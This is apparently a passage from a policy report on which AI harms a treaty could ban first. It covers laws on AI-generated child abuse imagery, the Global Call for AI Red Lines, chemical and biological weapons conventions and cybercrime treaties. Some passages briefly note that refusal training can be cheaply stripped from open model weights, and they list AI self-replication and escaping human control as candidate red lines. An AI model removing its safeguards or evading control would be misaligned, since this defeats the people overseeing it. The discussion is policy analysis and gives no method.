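The most widely used figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender (Pandey, 2026).

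That comparison makes growth look steadier than it was. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos together in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* puts the videos alone at 3,443, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which implies 13 videos in 2024. Together, these numbers imply that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Images then increased again in 2026. The figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked.

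Offenders share AI models as well as the images made with them. The factsheet describes one anonymous web page with links to models that reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. IWF also mentions a free model for making new images of a girl it calls Olivia, who was abused from the age of three to eight.

### Single-purpose tools and general image models

Before 2026, British law prohibited making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM, but it did not prohibit models tuned to produce it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills that gap for England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The offence applies to any "thing" made or adapted for creating CSAM, so it covers a file of model weights as well as a website that produces images on request. People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what the thing was,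 or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Ministers had not brought this part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* into force by late August 2026. The provisions on undressing tools seem to have taken effect sooner. In a July note on the Act, the law firm DWF included provisions on intimate image generators among those that took effect on 29 June, although it expected further steps on intimate image abuse. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, had already become an offence on 6 February under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

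EU lawmakers also responded to failures of general-purpose systems. The German broadcaster DW links their ban on non-consensual intimate images to incidents early in 2026, when people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers CSAM, including wholly synthetic material, and the other covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Both bans took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Companies that violate Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

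A provider may not market a system built to produce either kind of material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably produces the material without significant modification and lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the material.

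Three cases show how far the British and European rules differ. An offender who retrains an open model on pictures of one child and sells the retrained model would fall under both. The EU prohibits a general image service that produces CSAM in response to simple prompts because its filters are poor, but the British offence probably does not apply because the company did not make the service for that purpose. If someone uses extensive retraining to remove the protections from a well-protected open model, that person would be liable and the original developer probably would not be, although EU law may still expect the developer to take reasonable corrective steps after learning of the misuse.

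The British offence is a possession ban, so it covers making and keeping the tool as well as using it. The European Union deliberately lets providers develop the technical ability to generate images, but restricts what they market and how people use it. A treaty could combine the two by banning possession of single-purpose tools and requiring safeguards on general models. States would accept the possession ban more easily because it imposes no duties on legitimate companies.

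Undressing tools show why the second question, about telling harmful uses from lawful ones, matters even when nobody defends the harm. The same picture may be lawful if the person in it consented. The regulation also has to allow medical imaging and virtual clothes fitting, and it excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Many victims are children, for whom consent makes no difference. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these fakes came from AI. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them, but it does not ban the tools.

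### Exemptions for testers and police

A developer can only be sure that a model won't produce CSAM by trying to make it do so, and a successful attempt creates an illegal image. Britain addresses this by authorising particular testers. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can also let approved organisations possess the tuned models, for instance to learn what they can do. The Act provides separate defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, which regulates online safety.

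The EU relies on national law instead. Its CSAM prohibition does not apply where a member state recognises a "without right" defence, meaning the person had lawful authority. The recitals mention investigations by the authorities and tests of whether a system complies. This saves lawmakers from drawing up a common list, but a tester working in several countries may face different rules in each.

A treaty on CSAM could safely let each government choose whom to authorise, because no government has much reason to abuse that power. The same clause would be dangerous in an agreement on pathogens. Governments worry about one another's authorised laboratories at least as much as about terrorists, so exempting anything a state approves would protect the programmes its rivals most want to restrain. Drafters who expect to reuse a CSAM agreement as a model would do better to list the permitted purposes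 and require states to report whom they have authorised.

### The dispute over wholly synthetic images

American constitutional law treats sexual images of invented children differently from those of real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even when the images were not legally obscene, mainly because producing them involves abuse. In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appear to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

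The government had argued that virtual images encourage abusers and can help them groom children. It also argued that such images make it harder to prosecute people who possess real ones, since defendants can claim that theirs are fake. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that virtual images record no crime, that their production creates no victims, and that any link to later abuse was indirect. The government could not suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. Kennedy also doubted that producers would risk prosecution by abusing real children if they could sell indistinguishable computer images. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but left open whether a ban might become constitutional if technology made real and virtual images impossible to tell apart.

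Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. It covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor, though defendants can escape some charges by proving that no actual child was involved. A separate offence applies to obscene images of minors, whether or not the child exists. Obscenity falls outside free-speech protection, but prosecutors have to prove that an image is obscene, partly by reference to community standards. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court also upheld a ban on offering or requesting material as child pornography, even if the material does not exist.

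The prohibition is weaker for private possession. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 decision that protects private possession of obscene material. Charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

Generative AI strengthens the case for a broader ban because it has made Thomas's hypothetical problem a practical one, and because a model trained on abuse imagery depends on real victims even when the child in its output is invented. But the second argument does not cover a model trained only on lawful pictures of clothed children and adults. European law has had a similar gap. The new Article 5 ban takes its definition of CSAM from the 2011 directive, which let member states exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps for private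 use, if no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of sharing.

The United States could therefore refuse to join a treaty that required every party to criminalize all synthetic images of child sexual abuse, or could join with a reservation. Drafters could avoid this by applying the strictest obligations to images of identifiable children and to tools trained on real abuse material, while leaving states some choice about wholly invented images. The treaty would be weaker, but it would keep the United States, one of the two countries that matter most for a cap on training, in the agreement.

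### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to make governments choose specific prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, led it. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the chief scientist of OpenAI and several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They urged governments to have an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

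The call itself lists no prohibitions. Its accompanying questions and answers offer examples, without endorsing any of them, and divide them into two groups:

- *Uses*, which concern what people and organisations may do with AI: controlling nuclear launches, killing without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, posing as a human, generating CSAM or manipulating children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion.
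- *Behaviours*, which concern what AI systems can do: attacking critical infrastructure, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, copying or improving themselves without authorisation, and continuing to run when humans have lost control of them.

Whether a rule bans a use or a system's behaviour depends as much on whom it binds as on the harm. The Global Call treats CSAM as a use, but the EU also treats it as a behaviour, because a provider can break the rule before anyone has misused the product. A ban on a use need not bind developers, but a ban on a behaviour always requires someone to test the system. Negotiators can therefore turn an easy prohibition into a more demanding one without changing the harm it addresses.

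A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the examples were not red lines, which the critic defined as clear thresholds that trigger drastic action when crossed. The critic argued that models arguably gave some help with weapons of mass destruction already, that governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and that the skills needed for self-replication improved gradually with no obvious place to stop. To illustrate the problem, the critic wrote some deliberately bad lines in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. The critic also predicted conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had supported different things.

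Segerie answered that the call was a first step and finding the best lines the second. He conceded that behaviours have a grey area but denied that a threshold needs a natural basis. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants pick an acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, and could have picked another. A technical body could define and update the AI thresholds, so the treaty would not have to. As an example of a precise line, he cited a rule OpenAI had set for itself. The company would halt development if, for several months, AI sped up its research so much that a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The halt would last until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

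An arbitrary threshold can work, as Segerie argues, but aviation regulators can count crashes and inspect aircraft, while no outsider can currently measure how fast a rival country's laboratory is improving its models. The number also determines what states must give up, so leaving it to a technical body postpones the main disagreement. The critic's worry about signatories applies to governments too, because a state can support a ban on "loss of control" while expecting the threshold to permit everything it is building.

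The organisers have since made the list more specific and added the protection of children and superhuman persuasion to the original eight examples. The entry on cyberattacks now includes systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. In six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. It reports that the same six areas came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weak evidence that governments agree, because people who attend a workshop on red lines already tend to favour them, and naming an area is much easier than accepting a prohibition.

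By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement demanded in the call. The call set a deadline of the end of the year for a treaty to be in operation, but the organisers' own timetable had a more modest goal for that date, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

### Why the easiest bans often add little

Candidates that do well on the first four questions tend to be harms that national law already covers. Most countries punish people who share photographs of child sexual abuse, so a treaty limited to those would require almost nothing new of governments. A CSAM agreement would be valuable for adding what national laws still lack, such as offences for specialised tools and duties for companies whose general models produce the material. Opposition also starts with these additions, and the British government felt it had to reassure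 AI developers about even a narrow offence.

The European amendments show that a popular ban can pass quickly and that other measures can be attached to it. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and adopted the regulation on 29 June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, members approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same regulation postponed other obligations under the AI Act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the bans through the wrong procedure and that the package as a whole weakened the Act. It is unclear from the vote whether the bans helped the delays pass, but a legislator who disliked the delays could stop them only by also voting against a ban on abuse images. Diplomats could face the same choice over a treaty.

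EDRi also complains that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. An international agreement could fill this gap in domestic law by requiring each party to apply its ban to exports. This would impose a small cost on states whose companies sell such systems.

Of the six candidates, a ban on specialised CSAM tools would be the quickest to negotiate, and a ban on AI help with biological or chemical weapons would best prepare governments for limits on frontier models. The weapons ban would take longer because governments with medical and defensive research would bargain over exemptions, but they would also have to agree on who tests the most capable models and who sees the results. A CSAM agreement could settle some of the same questions if it required developers to test general models before release and report failures to a common body.

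## Deciding what to ban: the record of chemical and biological weapons

After choosing a harm, negotiators must decide exactly what to prohibit. A *use ban* forbids using something but, unlike a possession ban, lets states develop and keep it. A capability ban would go further and take away the equipment and knowledge needed to make it. Between 1899 and 1993, governments moved from use bans to possession bans on poison gas and germ weapons. No other history better supports starting with an easy agreement.

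### From banning use to banning possession

Governments first banned gas before any army had developed gas shells. In a declaration made at The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use projectiles "the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (NDU Press, 2020). According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates accepted this largely because they thought it unimportant. The declaration applied only to wars among its members, and it lapsed if an outsider joined. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and armies then used gas almost daily until the war ended.

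The Versailles Treaty of 1919 forbade Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons, but did not impose the same ban on the victors. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan considered a rule for themselves. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how their experts advised against a general ban. The experts reported that nobody could supervise research, and that restricting production was impractical because industry needed several of the war gases. They recommended banning only gas attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American delegation cited public opinion to overrule its own experts, and the conference agreed to a treaty prohibiting all use of gas in war. The treaty never took effect because it also restricted submarines, which led France to refuse to ratify it.

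In 1925 the United States tried again at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, this time proposing a ban on exporting gas for use in war. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) explains that countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them with no way to respond to rivals that had one, and that the delegates had no good way to separate war gases from commercial chemicals. The delegates concluded that a trade ban had little value unless every state gave up using gas, so they signed a separate protocol banning its use, based on the Washington text. Poland proposed adding germ warfare, and nobody opposed this. The American delegate called such warfare "so revolting and so foul" that all civilised nations must condemn it.

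The Geneva Protocol took effect in 1928 and had 146 parties by April 2025. It leaves states free to make and store chemical and biological weapons, and it binds its parties only towards one another. Many governments also added reservations that released them if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore calls it "a no-first-use agreement". The reservations made joining low-risk, because a state that kept its own gas would lose little if others broke their word. They also gave each member a reason to keep a stockpile as long as its rivals had one. Even so, the United States did not ratify the protocol before the Second World War, according to FAS's *Geneva Protocol*.

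In the late 1960s governments separated biological from chemical weapons and dealt first with biological weapons, which were easier to ban. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes them as easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them. Members remain bound by it even if an enemy violates it, whereas an enemy's violation could release them from their duties under the Geneva Protocol. But the convention has no inspectors, and members who suspect a violation can do little beyond consulting one another or complaining to the UN Security Council. Article IX also requires members to keep negotiating towards a similar ban on chemical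 weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and took effect in April 1997. It bans both possession and use, and it requires members to destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they do. This ban was harder for the largest military powers to accept. The United States held nearly 28,600 tonnes of chemical weapons in 1990, and only Russia held more, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

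### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles dual-use chemicals

Technical committees of the League of Nations took up the problem that the delegates of 1925 had failed to solve. Their solution, the *general purpose criterion*, first appeared in full in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932–34. It defines a weapon by what its owner intends to do with it. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes.

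The convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control at home

For example, a plastics manufacturer may buy hundreds of tonnes of phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War. The same gas becomes a chemical weapon if an army stores it for use against enemy troops. The condition on types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure when they cannot know what an owner intends. A defence laboratory can plausibly claim to need sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks, but not several tonnes of it.

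The definition does not depend on a list, so it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The convention does have three lists, called schedules, but mainly to direct inspectors' attention. UK government guidance (2016) and *Thresholds*, from India's authority for the convention (NACWC), give the levels above which inspectors may visit a plant.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Plants open to routine inspection |
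|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use | Sarin, mustard gas | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Above 200 tonnes a year |
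| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of large plants | Many solvents | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The quantities for Schedules 2 and 3 are triggers, like some compute thresholds, and a company that exceeds these quantities has to accept inspectors. Schedule 1 also has a ceiling of one tonne in total per state, and states may have these chemicals only for research, medicine or protection. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that states may transfer them only to other members. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. The drafters could set a strict ceiling for Schedule 1 because almost no business depends on those chemicals.

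Verification starts with what states report about themselves. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that a new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, the plants that made them and its plans for destroying both. Companies report their chemical production through their governments each year. Routine inspections then check these declarations. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative, and inspectors cannot use them to search for a factory that a government has not declared.

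Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that the inspection can take place at any facility, declared or not. The inspected government has no right to refuse. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 24 years, from 1997 to 2021. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Governments probably hesitate because a request can expose their intelligence sources and because an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no record by which to judge whether it does.

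Inspectors have a much better record of overseeing the destruction of weapons that states have declared. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, completing the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The total was 72,304 tonnes over 26 years (OPCW, 2023). The OPCW had 193 members at the time, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the convention.

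Even the Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban the capability to make chemical weapons. Members must destroy or convert plants that made weapons, but they keep their chemical industries, and a country with a large one could start making gas again. Lewis recalls that negotiators on biological weapons once considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs. Few governments would accept such broad controls on ordinary business.

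### How states broke the bans

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but continued to develop biological weapons in secret. Other members could not inspect its laboratories, and the programme came to light only when defectors described it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the lack of verification and too much reliance on states' own reports. In this case an unverified possession ban was arguably worse than a use ban, because the United States had shut down its own offensive programme and could not tell that the Soviet Union was continuing. Under a use ban, each side expects the other to keep weapons and prepares for them.

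Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues cite its concern that inspectors would learn companies' proprietary information. Yet the American chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention only a few years earlier. One difference is that the amount of material a site holds reveals much less about a biological weapons programme than about a chemical one. A state that wants a large stock of nerve agent has to buy precursors by the tonne, but it can grow a stock of bacteria from a few vials within weeks. Inspectors looking for biological weapons would therefore have to examine many more laboratories and would learn less from each. At Geneva in 1925, the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski had already warned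 that germs could be made more cheaply than gas and "with absolute secrecy", and that even a very small release could spread widely.

A review meeting in 2022 set up a working group, and talks on verification resumed. By the end of the group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of a draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure makes inspections look closer than they are, because the points in the verification section, though nearly all settled, only list what future discussions might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 meeting, warned that if delegates fail to agree, "the whole process risks imploding".

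The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum would be more productive. He thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, since it could support work on investigating alleged attacks. The subject has also widened since the talks began. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture.

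Inspections did not prevent violations of the chemical ban either. Syria joined the convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international teams removed and destroyed the weapons it declared. But it had not declared everything, and Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons and obstructing inspectors. In 2021 the other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. This did not force it to disarm, and Russia protected it from stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

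In March 2018 attackers used Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok agents were not yet on any schedule, so the convention's routine reporting rules did not specifically cover them, but the general purpose criterion already made them illegal as weapons. Members added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019 through a simplified procedure that does not require every government to ratify the change, and OPCW (2020) told members what they would then have to declare. The listings took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Novichok and a chemical that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

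Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile less than six months before the Salisbury attack. The 72,304 tonnes therefore include only what governments were willing to declare. In July 2023 AFP listed Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as members suspected of keeping undeclared stocks (The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023)).

### Did the use ban lead to the possession ban?

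The 1993 convention was far more demanding than the 1925 protocol, and the two states with the most chemical weapons to give up ratified it. But it came 68 years later, so causes other than the protocol could explain this.

Some of the protocol's influence is easy to document. Because it did not settle which chemicals were weapons, League committees developed the criterion that the later conventions use. In 1987 it gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for investigating gas attacks in the war between Iran and Iraq. The Biological Weapons Convention built on the protocol and kept chemical weapons on the agenda through Article IX. These contributions made a possession ban easier to write and justify, but they do not explain why governments with large stockpiles became willing to destroy them.

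Iraq used gas repeatedly during the 1980s, and in January 1989 governments met in Paris to discuss the use of chemical weapons. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* records that they reaffirmed the protocol and urged others to join it. As the Cold War ended, Washington and Moscow had less reason to fear each other's gas. In May 1991, less than three months after an American-led coalition had defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons, President George H. W. Bush promised to give up the right to retaliate with them and to destroy all American stocks once a convention banning them took effect. Part of the American stockpile would have disappeared without a treaty, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the older weapons in 1985, although it was also paying for new ones.

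Many writers attribute all the bans to the low military value of gas, which drifts with the wind and which troops with masks and training can survive. Britain counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed in the First World War, of whom 3.3 per cent died, although The Trench notes that official statistics left out whole categories of victims. Delegates at the Washington conference prohibited gas but put off any rules for aircraft, which their armed forces wanted to develop. The Hague delegates of 1899 had also banned dropping explosives from balloons, for five years. Governments renewed that ban in 1907, but it came to nothing once air forces had become important, so an early agreement was evidently not enough to stop a weapon that armies valued.

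Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, rejects this explanation. He and Nina Tannenwald note that militaries have often judged gas useful. During the Second World War, the United States did not use it against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, even though gas would have been very effective there and Japan could not have retaliated with its own. They argue that a taboo, a widely shared belief that using gas is unacceptable, has restrained states more than calculations of what they would lose by using it.

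They also attribute much of the taboo to luck. The Hague declaration passed because it seemed unimportant, and it later allowed diplomats to present each new ban as repeating an old one. Without it, they write, governments would probably not have agreed on a ban between the wars. In the 1920s the chemical industry and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger from gas to win tariffs and funding, which frightened the public and strengthened the campaign to prohibit gas. Armies then neglected to prepare for gas warfare, partly because of the legal and moral opposition, and by 1939 most were poorly prepared. This helps explain why they did not use gas.

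Changes in how governments defend using gas support this account. Germany argued in 1915 that gas was no crueller than artillery, and an American senator told his colleagues in the 1920s that it was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Even when Iraq broke the rule in the 1980s, it did not argue that gas was an ordinary weapon. It denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then described its use as an exception justified by self-defence.

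Violations are harder to interpret. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36. Price and Tannenwald think Italy and Iraq found it easier to break the rule because people regarded it as a standard for wars between "civilised" nations. But Ethiopian soldiers had little protection against gas and could not retaliate with it, so its military value would also explain Italy's attacks. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argues that the 2013 sarin attack in Syria strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and other countries reacted with outrage. But if compliance and violations both count as support for the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. The denials show that the stigma existed, but it was too weak to stop a government fighting for survival from carrying out more attacks.

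Other scholars see the aversion to poison as older than any treaty. *Poison Weapons Taboo* reports that Michael Mandelbaum suggested a genetic basis for it, while John Ellis van Courtland Moon found its origins "deep and ultimately mysterious". If either is right, a newer harm may not acquire the same stigma even if a treaty bans it, because people have had no time to develop a similar aversion.

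The taboo and military-value explanations are more compatible than they look, because the ban itself may have lowered the military value of gas. Officers have less use for a weapon they do not train with and cannot expect to use. By the end of the Cold War, stockpiles were already expensive to maintain and politically embarrassing, so governments would lose little by giving them up. On this reading, the 1925 ban helped make the 1993 convention possible, and later events determined its timing. The evidence that the 1925 ban helped is moderate and rests mainly on American restraint against Japan and on the changing excuses.

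The history is less encouraging as a model for AI. Armies had used gas heavily by 1918, so a first agreement can apparently still help after a technology is in use. But industry could do without nerve gas, while businesses and armed forces increasingly depend on general AI models. A ban on use would also have to shape military habits over decades, while the technology changed many times.

### What a purpose-based definition would mean for AI

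Lewis argues that AI "is not a weapon" and that governments should amend existing treaties before writing new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does much of what an amendment would need to do. It covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", so a poison designed by an AI system counts as a chemical weapon if someone makes it for use as one. A state that knowingly supplied a model to help others make such a weapon would break the convention's rule against assistance. But possessing a model that can design poisons does not in itself violate the convention, just as possessing a chemistry textbook does not.

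A treaty could extend the general purpose criterion to such models. For example, it might prohibit any AI system that can substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons, unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and its capabilities and the access people have to it fit those purposes. Permitted purposes could include medicine, protection against disease and safety testing. In this rule, "capabilities" replaces types of chemical and "access" replaces quantities.

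The rule gives sensible answers in some cases. If someone trains a model on methods for making toxins and sells it to militants, the training data and the buyers show the purpose. The British offence for tools that make child abuse images works the same way. A vaccine laboratory could keep a model that redesigns viruses if only vetted staff used it and the laboratory kept records. If it then published the model for anyone to download, its purpose might still be medical, but the open access would no longer fit that purpose. A company that served a general model to millions of people could comply by blocking dangerous requests.

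As with the schedules, regulators could then sort models into groups. Models built for weapons work would be banned, much as most uses of sarin are, specialised biological models would have to be declared, and large general models above some level of capability would be inspected. The list would need constant revision, since a model can gain new abilities through further training or better software around it. Listing Novichok took 27 months, which would be a long time in AI. Lewis doubts that anyone yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last.

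The analogy is weakest on quantity. A tonne of nerve agent is evidence of intent because research does not need so much. A single copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is enough for both a clinic and a weapons programme, and anyone who has the file can copy it almost for free. An inspector would learn very little from counting copies. Access is a better measure, but an inspector would have to examine user records and security controls, which a government can change as soon as the inspection ends.

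A model's purpose can also change almost instantly. A factory that makes pesticides has to obtain other precursors, alter its equipment and fill munitions before it has a chemical arsenal, and each step takes time and may leave traces. The user of a biological model may only have to ask it a different question. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, someone with the weights can often remove that training at modest cost. The same model on the same computer might therefore go from lawful to prohibited within hours. Someone would still need materials and skill to turn its answers into a weapon, and older kinds of control can still apply to those steps.

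Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors could watch a shell being taken apart and know that it would never be fired, but inspectors who watch a government delete a model learn nothing about copies elsewhere. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because a state can rebuild a destroyed stock from a hidden vial. The Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors after half a century, may therefore be a better guide to the difficulties of an AI agreement than the more successful Chemical Weapons Convention.

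A purpose-based rule is more practical when the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer can then judge the purpose of each request, refuse some, and suspend users who keep trying. Once the weights are public, nobody can do this. Drafters who want to regulate purpose would have to make it developers' main duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. Companies and countries that favour open models would lose some freedom to release them, so this would no longer be an easy first agreement.

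## Choosing between criminal law and limits on states: the record of cybercrime treaties

A treaty can restrain governments, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or require them to punish private offenders. Proposals to start by targeting AI-made abuse images or AI help for terrorists usually rely on criminal law, as cybercrime treaties do. The oldest cybercrime treaty dates from 2001, long enough ago to see whether governments that agreed to punish hackers later restricted their own hacking.

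### Why governments prefer to punish criminals

In a criminal-law treaty, a state promises to make certain acts crimes, to give its police the powers to investigate them, and to help police in other countries. It gives up nothing it uses, and it gains foreign help with its own cases and often a reason to expand police powers at home. Other members can check much of its compliance by reading its statutes. When a state falls short, it is often because it lacks money or trained investigators.

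A limit on states requires a government to stop doing something it finds useful, such as spying on a rival's networks or preparing to disable the rival's power grid. Intelligence agencies do this work in secret and sometimes through criminal groups they can disown, so other governments struggle to tell who is keeping the agreement.

To avoid restraining governments, drafters of cybercrime treaties make most acts criminal only if someone commits them "without right". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) explains that the phrase protects police and researchers who have good reason to handle illegal material. It also exempts whatever a government lawfully authorises to keep public order, protect national security or investigate crime.

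Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient files. If a gang did it for ransom, the gang's government must treat the break-in as a crime and help the hospital's country investigate. If an intelligence service did it under its own country's law, its government can say the officers had the right to do it. The hospital's country may still charge the officers, but their government is unlikely to hand them over.

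### The Budapest Convention and its protocols

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted the Convention on Cybercrime in November 2001. It took effect in July 2004 and is better known as the Budapest Convention. Countries elsewhere can join by invitation, and the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria have done so. Members must outlaw:

- breaking into computer systems, intercepting private data, damaging data and disrupting systems
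- making, selling or possessing tools for those purposes
- forgery and fraud committed by computer
- producing, distributing or possessing CSAM
- infringing copyright on a commercial scale

Most of these offences concern what a person does to a computer or to someone's property. Article 9, on CSAM, is the main rule against harmful content. Many negotiators also wanted to include racist propaganda. But according to the explanatory report, some delegations had strong concerns about freedom of expression, and the committee could not reach consensus. It left the subject to a separate protocol, which opened for signature in January 2003.

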